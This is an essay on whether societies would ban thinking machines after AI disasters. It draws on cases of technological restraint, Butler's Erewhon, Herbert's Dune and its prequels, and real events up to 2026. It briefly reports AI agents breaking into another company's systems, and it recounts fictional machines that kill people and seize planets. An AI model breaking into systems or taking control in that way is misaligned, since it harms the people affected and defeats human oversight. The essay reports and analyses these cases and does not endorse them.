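# Would a civilisation give up thinking machines after AI disasters? Imagined bans and real cases of technological restraint

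## The idea, and how real cases can test it

Outlawing thinking machines is a recurring idea in fiction and political argument. In the usual story, a society builds machines that do work people had thought needed a mind. After a disaster, or after someone persuades the public that one is coming, the society destroys the machines and bans new ones. Samuel Butler told such a story in *Erewhon* in 1872. The best-known version is the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the background of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Opponents of advanced AI now use the name as a slogan.

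No civilisation has yet given up advanced AI, so the idea can't be tested directly. But governments, companies and scientists have given up other promising technologies, sometimes after an accident, and those cases provide some indirect evidence. Using that evidence requires stating the idea precisely.

### A chain of four claims

The idea has four steps: an experiment with AI fails badly, people blame the technology and not only its operators, they ban or abandon it, and the refusal lasts. Each step could fail to happen even if the earlier ones did, so the whole sequence is much less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has good estimates for any of the steps.

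Writers on AI policy call the failure at the start of the chain a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger and may change policy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is an essay whose authors want an immediate halt to work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). It says a warning shot can change policy only if it comes early enough for people to react and is vivid, sudden and surprising. The public must also trace it to AI and turn against further development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. A run of small failures may never meet these conditions, because people get used to each one. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

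Blame is uncertain even after a catastrophe. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. The AI company's logs could show whether AI was used, unless the attacker had spread the work over several accounts and models. If armed robots put down a riot, the public might well blame the police department and the manufacturer. Developers do scrap individual AI systems, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) gathers such cases from incident databases and a survey of practitioners. But people withdraw a single product when they blame that product rather than AI in general.

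Even if the public does blame AI, it may still want more of it. After a large cyberattack, companies and governments would probably buy AI for defence, and Anthropic has already justified continued development by arguing that defenders need the same abilities that attackers misuse. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 is a clear example of a shock that worked this way. It frightened Americans, but they did not turn against rockets. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts how their government poured money into research and the space race began.

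The essay's pessimistic grades for each imagined disaster are rough judgements about events that have not happened, and they suit its argument for acting now, before a disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats the response as less certain and concludes that preparation could sway it in either direction. The debate has had a real event to consider since July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why earlier signs of such an event had made so little impression.

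The refusal would also have to last. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even while they agree that they must. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast, researchers publish methods for training one model across scattered machines, and companies are racing to automate AI research itself. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how far the hardware can spread before governments lose that ability. But if it is right about the trend, governments would be less able to maintain a ban after a disaster in ten years than after one tomorrow.

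A society could also give up thinking machines without a disaster. Butler's fictional ban follows from an argument, and some real scientists have stopped work before anything went wrong.

### Four ways in which a technology stops

"Giving up" a technology can mean different things. A ban is a rule, backed by penalties, that forbids building or using the technology and has no end date. British law, for example, makes it a crime to try to bring a cloned child to birth. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt intended to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. In 1974, for example, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until the hazards had been assessed.

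Abandonment means that work on a technology stops, whether or not a rule forbids it. No law prohibited OGAS, a Soviet plan for an early kind of internet, but a committee ended it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, discusses this case among other technologies that people might have built but did not. People can also abandon a technology without any formal decision, because they lose interest. By Maas's account, electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, before buyers switched to petrol cars and then began to return to electric ones a century later.

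Only the ban looks much like the Butlerian Jihad, because a pause is meant to end and people can regain interest in a product as soon as it improves. The term "technological restraint" is best used more narrowly, for a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that its makers believed they could build and benefit from. By that definition, the long period when electric cars were out of favour was not restraint.

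### Joy's case for relinquishment

The most famous plea for this kind of restraint came from Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he called such restraint relinquishment.

Joy began by contrasting the weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines). An engineered germ or a self-copying robot can multiply, unlike a bomb. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the newer technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group could do what had once taken a state. Companies were also developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the earlier weapons.

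Joy then considered ways to avoid the danger. He argued that fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and that those who went might take the danger with them. Defensive shields would not be ready in time, or would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. For example, Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system to protect the biosphere from runaway tiny machines. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. The only option he saw left was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, and with it the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

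Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so the country was safer if it did not create them. Joy admitted that verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would be hard, especially when the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. For commercial technologies, inspectors would need to see into companies on a scale that no treaty had attempted, scientists would have to be willing to report wrongdoing even if doing so harmed them, and everybody would lose some privacy.

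Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not come. A bigger problem, which he partly saw, is that his precedent is a weapon no company was selling, while he thought commercial demand set the new technologies apart. He also feared that by the time people had learned from a disaster it would be too late, so he deliberately left out the first step of the story, in which a disaster changes their minds.

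### The view that somebody will build it anyway

Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) had dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the fullest recent argument for that view in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by advertising for engineers. They therefore have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument still deserves an answer.

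Some argue that inventions appear once their prerequisites exist, so if one inventor holds back, another will go ahead. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly drew the same conclusion from the telephone.

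Attempts to stop a valuable technology have therefore failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, then dropped the policy within about five years, once the software had spread over the internet. Nuclear power did shrink in America, but coal and gas could replace it. Barnett and colleagues think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built and kept. They concede that human cloning looks like a true exception, but discount it because cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of abstaining proves little.

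The British case is the strongest of these, because industrial machinery is one of the few technologies whose economic stakes approach those claimed for AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds little record of earlier attempts to regulate anything that could multiply output tenfold, and judges England's controls on machines and emigrating craftsmen largely ineffective. It concludes, more cautiously than Mechanize, that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but that there is no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

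The twin inventions are weaker evidence, because they show what happens when many people are free to look for the same thing, which they are not under a ban. The treatment of cloning also risks making the theory impossible to disprove. If every technology that people have successfully refused turns out, on inspection, not to have offered quick and overwhelming advantages, then no refusal could count against the theory. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago rejects the essay's total determinism and holds that people can still influence which technologies come first.

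The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is more guarded. *Technological completion conjecture* defines his conjecture of that name as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not stop. That condition leaves open the question in dispute here, whether people could decide to stop.

### Maas's survey of paths not taken

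Maas's Verfassungsblog essay comes closest to a systematic reply. He defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and he collects a wide range of cases. Some are delays. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms. Others are abandoned proposals and projects: radiological "death dust", the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, nuclear-powered aircraft, a belt of half a billion copper needles in orbit to carry American radio signals, and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most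 of them.

That last count covers nuclear weapons, the same technology that the Mechanize founders chose as their test, and the two sides do not really contradict each other. Most states that considered getting the bomb do not have it, but the bomb still exists. Maas's count is relevant to what one government will do, but a few holdouts are enough to prevent worldwide abandonment.

Maas also argues that his list is too short. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but a machine that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. Even when a record survives, later readers tend to assume that the machine would never have worked, and that its makers would have raced to build it if it could. History therefore looks more like uninterrupted invention than it was.

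This is a persuasive reason to distrust the feeling that restraint never happens, but it doesn't show how often restraint happens, because nobody knows how many technologies people seriously considered. Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it was. Secret work that continued under a ban leaves few records, so some bans that seem to have worked may have been broken without anyone finding out.

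A more damaging objection is that many of the listed technologies may simply not have been worth pursuing. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as frightening. DARPA, the American military's research agency, dropped its Strategic Computing programme for machines that think and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car to the masculine image of petrol engines and a taste for touring, though the limited range of early batteries seems a likelier cause. Weavers before 1733 could hardly have refused the flying shuttle, because they had not thought of it. Maas partly concedes the objection, writing that in some cases those in charge thought the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, and in others they were caught up in infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases, and those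 are the ones relevant to a society recoiling from AI.

A single country or institution held back more easily when the technology took a long time to develop and yielded nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible. He thinks the history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but not optimistic.

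The fuller study has apparently not appeared. In forum comments, Maas described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis, and promised a paper or post within a month or so. The notes to *Can we pause AI Development?*, a later podcast with him, still describe the list as incomplete. *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, his staff page at the research institute LawAI, lists selected publications up to May 2026, including a 2025 book on the global governance of AI but no study of restraint. The survey is therefore still a list of cases to investigate, and the causes in many entries are unsettled.

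### Five questions for every case

Counting entries will not settle much, so each case needs a closer look. Asking the same five questions about every case makes it possible to compare a novel with a reactor or a treaty.

1. What set the restraint off? An accident, an argument and a budget cut can all end a programme, but only the accident tests the belief that disaster turns people against a technology.
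2. What exactly did people forbid or give up? A rule against one use, or one company's withdrawal of one product, can leave the rest of the field untouched.
3. Who could enforce it? A government can police its own territory, but rivals abroad may carry on, and a promise among scientists binds only those who keep it.
4. What replaced the technology? Refusal is cheap when coal can stand in for uranium. It costs far more when nothing else does the job.
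5. How long did the restraint last, and what ended it? A halt of two weeks and a prohibition of two centuries are both restraint, but only the second resembles what the novelists imagined.

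## Samuel Butler's Erewhon: machines banned because of an argument

Butler's imagined ban began as a letter to a newspaper. In 1863 he was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently defended Charles Darwin's theory of evolution in the Christchurch *Press*. On 13 June the paper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it.

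The letter applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler suggested that all machines descend from the lever and have developed far faster than any animal or plant. In nature the struggle for survival decides which variations last, but people select among machines by keeping and improving the useful ones. For example, Butler thought the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day make clocks extinct. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

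Butler expected the takeover to be gentle. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. But he thought more men were becoming the machines' servants every day, and his remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He answered the objection that this was impossible by saying that the impossibility proved the servitude had already begun, so no practical objection could count against his argument. The Mechanize founders' treatment of human cloning has the same fault, though they argue from the opposite side.

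### How Erewhon lost its machines

Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler made the idea part of a fictional country's history. The narrator, a young man working on a sheep station, crosses a mountain range and finds a country that lives much as Europe did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Yet one of its main roads was once a railway, and the ruins of a station stand near the capital. A town museum holds rusted pieces of steam engines, an old railway carriage and some clocks and watches. The people had wrecked their machines on purpose, though the narrator guesses that the country ran out of coal and iron.

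Four or five centuries earlier (Butler gives both figures), Erewhon's machinery was far ahead of Victorian Europe's. Then a professor of "hypothetics", the local science of preparing for impossible situations, wrote a treatise arguing that machines would eventually supplant humanity, and he persuaded the country. Erewhonians argued for several years over which machines to destroy, especially a kind of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous. They agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle, and to forbid all further invention.

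The destruction caused great misery, and a reaction against it almost succeeded. The civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" lasted many years and, the narrator hears, halved the population. The anti-machinists won, then wiped out the opposition and burned the engineers' workshops along with every treatise on mechanics. Yet during the war they had used the most advanced weapons they could get and invented several new ones. Butler credits this policy to the university's Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion. He is joking about a real problem, since a party that gives up a technology before its enemies do may lose to them. Erewhon doesn't face this problem after the war, because mountains isolate it and it never has to compete with a country that kept its machines.

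Nothing replaced the engines. The narrator travels by horse-drawn carriage at thirty or thirty-five miles a day, crosses rivers by ferry and sees people shooting birds with crossbows. He also finds the Erewhonians healthy, handsome and good-natured, which makes the ban seem to have done little harm, but the generation that suffered for it had died centuries before.

### The trouble over a watch

The narrator learns about the ban by breaking it. Officials search him, find his pocket watch and show it to a magistrate, who looks at it with hatred and takes him to the museum to compare it with the broken watches there. The narrator gives up the watch and spends the following months as a prisoner. In Erewhon the courts punish illness, while people who steal or cheat receive sympathy and treatment. The law treats anyone who breaks the machine ban as having typhus, one of the worst crimes.

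Educated visitors later tell him not to worry. Nobody breaks the law any more, so a stranger can be treated leniently, and the watch will be a welcome curiosity for the capital's collection. Passions had cooled about two hundred years before he arrived, and antiquaries had then begun to look for surviving fragments and work out what each machine had done. They no more thought of using them than an English scholar thinks of using flint arrowheads.

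When the king asks about the watch, the narrator pretends that watches are dying out at home. He also describes a balloon flight, which the king does not believe. The leniency ends once the narrator has lost favour at court, and he hears that he will be prosecuted for owning the watch and trying to bring machinery back. He will formally be charged with having measles, because a jury might hesitate to convict him of having typhus.

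The narrator escapes in a balloon, which the queen has her workmen build because she wants to see a man rise into the sky. Antiquaries explain how the ancients made the gas. The ban is still in force after centuries, but the court applies it to people it dislikes and ignores it to satisfy the queen's curiosity. Burning the books did not destroy the knowledge. Scholars with no wish to revive machinery had recovered enough of it to help launch an aircraft, which is a problem for any plan, like Joy's, that depends on limiting what people know.

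### The professor's argument

Three chapters give the narrator's translation of the treatise, "The Book of the Machines". The professor begins with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have been certain that it could never produce conscious life, yet it did. He concludes that a new kind of mind might appear one day, and thinks the more advanced machines could be its beginnings.

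He then argues that consciousness has no clear starting point. He gives the examples of plants that close on a fly but ignore a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour involves a little consciousness, the workings of an advanced machine may involve some too. If it is purely mechanical, then conscious human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from steam engines in the same way. Conscious machines are possible in either case, though the argument does not show that they are likely.

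The professor's argument for that rests on how fast machines are developing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out that machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand and that the world may last another twenty million. He admits that even the most advanced existing machines are harmless, but he fears the rate at which they are becoming something else. This is an extrapolation, and he never explains why machines that grow stronger and more precise should also grow more conscious.

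His argument about dependence is better. He argues that if people lost every tool, all machine-made food and all knowledge of how to make machines, they would be extinct in six weeks. Anyone who neglects machinery falls behind competitors who improve it, so everybody has a reason to keep improving it, whatever the result for humanity. Steam power has also allowed the population to grow, so giving it up would already bring anarchy, and the longer people wait, the more they will suffer when they do. This argument doesn't require machines to be conscious or to want anything. *The Closing Window* reaches a similar conclusion about delay in restraining AI, for different reasons.

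The professor also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He says that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either, and that people may do for engines what the bee does for clover. He answers the claim that an engine has no will of its own by arguing that its driver has none either, since the driver stops the train where his employers have told him to and works because they provide his food and warmth.

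The professor cannot answer one objection. Some Erewhonians say that the machines will be kind masters, and that the change will take ten thousand years or more and be too gradual for anyone to mind. He replies only that he has nothing in common with people who think like this, and that the idea of machines surpassing his descendants horrifies him as much as the idea that his ancestors were not human. At the decisive point, then, his case for a ban rests on pride in his species. That pride contradicts his earlier argument, which used the descent of humans from lower forms of life to show that conscious machines were possible.

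### The reply that machines are limbs

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He held that a machine is a limb that people keep outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He concluded that machines are how human beings now evolve, not a rival species. His one serious fear was that machines would make life too easy, so that weak people would survive to pass on their weakness and the human body would waste away. Butler had published an early version of this reply in the *Press* in 1865 as a correction to a "previous correspondent", though he had written both pieces.

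The two writers disagree about whether machines have a future apart from the people who use them. A spade fits the limb theory because it does nothing once the digger puts it down. The professor's best example, a steam engine that oils itself and governs its own speed, looks less like a limb, although its owner still decides what it is for. The limb theory doesn't answer the professor's argument about dependence, since people may depend on a limb so heavily that they can't give it up. Most Erewhonians thought the professor had won the argument.

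### A line drawn by date

The ban is purely precautionary, since no machine in the book has hurt anybody. Of the four steps in the usual story, Erewhon skips the failed experiment and the blame, and its only catastrophe is the civil war that the ban causes.

The revised edition of 1901 includes a much older Erewhonian ban, on eating meat. A prophet persuaded the country that eating animals was wrong. People evaded the law by claiming that their sheep had committed suicide or that they had killed a calf in self-defence, and the law was falling out of use when a pestilence broke out. Priests blamed the meat-eaters, and stricter laws followed. People broke those too, and after several centuries the country repealed them. The disaster kept the law in force for a time but did not make people obey it. Butler does not explain why the machine ban held better. One likely reason is that the anti-machinists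 had wiped out everyone who opposed them. Another is that people can eat meat in secret, as one student does with a steak in his bedroom, but cannot hide a railway.

The choice of 271 years looks absurd, and Butler says only that it came from a series of compromises. But the professor's reasoning had made other kinds of limit very hard to draw. He had argued that a machine is merely a device, so an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, and that nobody can say where consciousness begins. He had also granted that the existing machines were harmless and that the danger was what they would become. If he was right, inspecting a machine's parts could not show whether it should be banned.

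With a cutoff date, officials need to know only whether people were using a machine before a certain year, and citizens can accept the rule without agreeing on what makes a machine dangerous. The professor had asked for a cutoff of 300 years, said that less would be insufficient, and would have preferred 500.

The drawback of a cut-off date is that a machine's age has little to do with its danger. The mangle threatened no one, and an extra year of use would not have made it safer. The number of years also owed more to bargaining than to any theory of risk. And a cut-off date cannot work alone, because an inventor could build something new out of permitted parts, which is presumably why Erewhon forbade all improvements as well. Some modern proposals set the limit in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Compute is at least a measure of the system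 itself, but like age, it stands in for a danger that is hard to define.

### What Butler was satirising

The professor may not speak for Butler. Reviewers of the first edition thought the machine chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin's theory. In his prefaces, Butler denied this, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He was aiming at another book, which he refused to name. It was probably *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

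So Butler himself described this early case for banning thinking machines as an example of bad reasoning. The novel also mocks the Erewhonians for accepting it, and its narrator calls them easily led and ready to sacrifice common sense whenever a philosopher out-argues them. On this reading, *Erewhon* is a warning against bans based on clever arguments at least as much as against machines. But Butler returned to the subject several times between 1863 and 1872 and argued both sides, so he probably thought it was more than a joke. The passages on dependence and competition remain sound even if he wrote them as parody.

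Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took the prediction seriously. He listed the three machine chapters among the references to his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In a lecture the following year, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as *Erewhon* describes. He did not call for a ban in either the paper or the lecture. Frank Herbert later brought the ban back into fiction with the Butlerian Jihad, which carries Butler's name.

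## Frank Herbert's Dune: a religious ban and what replaced the machines

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt that destroyed every computer and thinking robot. The plot concerns a war over the desert planet Arrakis, and no thinking machine appears in it. Herbert explained the revolt in a few lines of dialogue, a glossary entry and an appendix on religion, and he left its cause vague. The version many people have in mind, in which humans rise up against machines that rule them, comes from later writers.

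### What Herbert wrote about the revolt

The main explanation for the ban comes in the opening chapter, when Gaius Helen Mohiam talks to Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old heir to a noble house. Mohiam belongs to the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who train their minds and bodies and secretly steer politics. She tells Paul that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only allowed "other men with machines" to enslave them. Paul replies with the commandment that came out of the revolt, which the glossary gives as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Mohiam would have preferred a rule against machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. She also calls the lost machines a crutch and says that losing them forced human minds to develop.

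According to the glossary, the crusade lasted 93 years and targeted computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. In the appendix, Herbert describes two generations of chaos during which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted the principle "Man may not be replaced". He added another motive in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), where the emperor, Paul's son Leto II, says the rebels were attacking "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He means that people had let machines make judgements they should have made themselves.

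No machine malfunctions or attacks anyone in these passages. Herbert's rebels resent their own dependence and the people who profit from it. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* therefore concludes that humanity was less afraid of AI than of the people who designed and controlled it. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, goes further and calls the Jihad a war on technocracy rather than technology.

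That claim is too strong, because the commandment forbids the machine whoever owns it. Rebels who objected only to the owners could have kept the computers and shared them out. But McBryde is right that Herbert did not simply endorse the revolt. Mohiam is not a neutral witness, since her order is near the top of the society that followed. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), the last Dune novel Herbert completed, another Bene Gesserit leader attributes the Jihad to "mob motivation".

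### Other writers added the disaster

*The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume edited by Willis McNelly, gives the revolt a specific cause. A computer that runs a hospital has Jehanne Butler's unborn daughter aborted. Butler discovers that there was no medical reason for it and that the machine has been doing the same to other women. Her anger starts the revolt, which is named after her. Herbert wrote an approving foreword to the book but kept the right to tell the story differently.

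Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian told a third story in a trilogy of prequels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). Twenty people called the Titans seize power by exploiting humanity's dependence on machines. One of them gives an AI too much control, and the AI, Omnius, takes over most of the inhabited planets. Erasmus, a robot under Omnius's rule, experiments on human captives and kills the infant son of a prisoner, Serena Butler. The killing sets off an uprising, and the rebels destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to get rid of the copy of Omnius there.

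In both of these versions, terrible harm done by a machine provokes the revolt, unlike in Herbert's own account. The hospital case in the *Encyclopedia* is the closer match to a warning shot, because society survives the harm and Butler traces it to a machine. Her discovery is also important to the revolt, because the other women had apparently not known that the machine was at fault.

In the prequels, by contrast, the machines have ruled for centuries by the time Serena Butler's son dies, and her followers are fighting a war of liberation, so nobody has to persuade a legislature or give up a profitable product. The story also depends on humans being able to win after losing control, which Bill Joy doubted. The prequels still keep part of Mohiam's complaint, since the Titans were humans who used machines to dominate other people before an AI dominated everyone.

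So *Dune*, at least as Herbert wrote it, is a poor example of an AI disaster leading to a ban. The revolt he describes is closer to a political and religious movement against dependence on machines.

### How the ban holds

The Imperium, the empire in which *Dune* takes place, has advanced machinery, including starships, force shields and aircraft that beat their wings. Unlike Samuel Butler's Erewhonians, its people have given up only machines that do the work of a mind. Early in the novel, someone tries to kill Paul with a hunter-seeker, a floating sliver of metal that can kill by entering the body. Because of the ban, a hidden human operator has to steer it from nearby.

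Herbert's ban is harder to apply than Erewhon's cut-off date, because whether a machine is "in the likeness of a human mind" is a matter of opinion. A pocket calculator does something that once needed a mind, yet few people would call it a likeness of one. Under Mohiam's wording, "counterfeit", the ban might cover only machines that pass for people. Herbert never has a court settle the point, and the ban seems to work because people avoid machines that come anywhere near breaking it.

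They do so mainly out of religious feeling. According to the appendix, leaders of the rival faiths met after the Jihad and compiled a common scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible, which contains the commandment. Children of noble houses learn it by heart, as Paul's reply shows. Herbert says little about trials or punishments, but the prequels by other writers make the threat of death explicit. In *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), set eighty years after the war ends, an anti-technology movement called the Butlerians hunts down surviving machines and kills people it accuses of using them.

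Two other features make the ban easier to keep. The revolt reached all of known humanity, so no foreign power went on building computers. Some powerful organisations also had reason to support the ban. The Bene Gesserit and the Spacing Guild, which controls travel between the stars, both sold human skills that machines might have replaced. They encouraged the religious leaders to meet, though Herbert does not say that they did it to protect their business.

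### Human substitutes for machines

Those skills are Herbert's most original addition to the idea of a ban. People in *Dune* trained other people to do what computers had done, rather than going back to older tools as the people of Erewhon did with horses and ferries.

Mentats are people trained to serve as human computers. Great families employ them to remember huge amounts of information, calculate and work out what rivals are likely to do. Their training doesn't free them from human weaknesses. Thufir Hawat, the Atreides family's Mentat, suspects Paul's mother of treason because he reasons from evidence that an enemy has planted. After the Atreides fall, their enemies capture him, poison him and control him by supplying the antidote in his food.

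The Guild's navigators replace the computers that might otherwise guide starships. They take large doses of melange, or "spice", a drug that lets them see a little way into the future and choose a safe path. The drug is addictive, withdrawal is fatal, and nobody in the novel has an adequate substitute for it.

Spice comes only from Arrakis. The Imperium's civilisation had once rebelled against dependence on machines, but by refusing to let them navigate, it has made its trade, its armies and its government depend on this one substance. At the end of the novel, Paul exploits this by threatening to destroy spice production for ever. The Guild takes his side out of fear, and the emperor has to give up his throne.

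The political system is feudal. An emperor shares power with noble houses that hold whole planets as fiefs, and a rigid class system keeps most people in the station where they were born. McBryde reads this as Herbert's judgment that the Jihad led to stagnation instead of freedom. But Herbert never states that the ban caused feudal rule, and he could have put an emperor in charge of a society with computers. The link is still plausible, because copying a computer program costs almost nothing, whereas a Mentat needs years of training and can work in only one place at a time. Only the rich can afford Mentats, and whoever controls the schools decides how many are trained.

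### Makers at the edge of the rule

Some people never fully accepted the ban. The glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that led the Imperium in machine culture and escaped the more severe effects of the Jihad. In *God Emperor of Dune*, set about 3,500 years after the first novel, Leto II keeps his secret journals with an Ixian device that records his thoughts. He also knows that the Ixians are trying to build a machine to replace the Guild's navigators. He tolerates a good deal of this because he finds it useful, much as Erewhon's queen let her workmen build a balloon. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about 1,500 years later, Ixian machines steer ships and the Guild has lost its monopoly.

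The ban first weakens in navigation, where people lose the most by obeying it. Leto had hoarded the remaining spice, so anyone who could navigate without it stood to gain money and independence. Taboo had been enough to protect the ban while human navigators were available at a price people would pay.

By Herbert's dates, the prohibition lasts far longer than any human law has, but this is not evidence about real bans, because a novelist can make a taboo last as long as the plot requires. Popular Science suggests that the Jihad mainly let Herbert avoid dealing with far-future AI so that he could write about power, gender and social structures. His account of what replaced the machines is more useful, because it raises the practical question of who would do the machines' work under any ban, and how much power that would give them.

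### From novel to political slogan

On 30 June 2021 the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He wanted to ban AI research by treating it the way people treat human–animal hybrids. Hoel distrusted arguments that multiply the size of a possible catastrophe by its probability. He appealed instead to the moral feeling that a machine mind would be an abomination, which is in effect the taboo from *Dune* without the war.

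One clear advantage of a taboo is that people who find something abhorrent don't need to settle how dangerous it is before refusing to do it, and they may keep refusing when it becomes profitable. Hoel has difficulty saying what should cause the revulsion. An early reply, *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, agreed that people should not create abominations but rejected the ban, arguing that nobody can tell when an AI has become conscious because nobody knows exactly how human consciousness works. Ted Wade, one of Hoel's readers, objected in the comments that intelligence and consciousness may not need each other and that people pursue them for different reasons. If Wade is right, a taboo on conscious machines could leave companies free to build extremely capable systems that feel nothing but would still be dangerous.

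The phrase spread well beyond supporters of a ban. The Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut opened *The Gods of Logic* (2024), an essay in Harper's Magazine, by wondering how many people had died in the Jihad, as if it were a real event. James Poulos's book *Human Forever* led readers to ask him when the real Jihad would begin. In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* he opposed the idea, arguing that the story tempts people to repeat its mistakes. He was also alarmed that air strikes on data centres had become an influential proposal among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

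Poulos's worry about violence has some basis in Herbert's writing. Herbert was wary of religious crowds, and he chose the word "jihad" for the war in which they destroyed the machines. The slogan therefore implies much more than a law against large AI models, even when that is all a campaigner wants.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a security gate on fire, and SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that security staff put out the fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. The authorities say he arrived there less than an hour after the attack and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors say he was carrying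 a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives, and court filings quote him as warning of "impending extinction".

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, as El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports. They also charged him with attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. According to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in state court in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he acted during a mental health crisis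 and did not want to harm anyone. She has called the case a property crime at most.

On 8 July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Prosecutors must show at that hearing that they have enough evidence to go to trial. The court also heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She also said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment.

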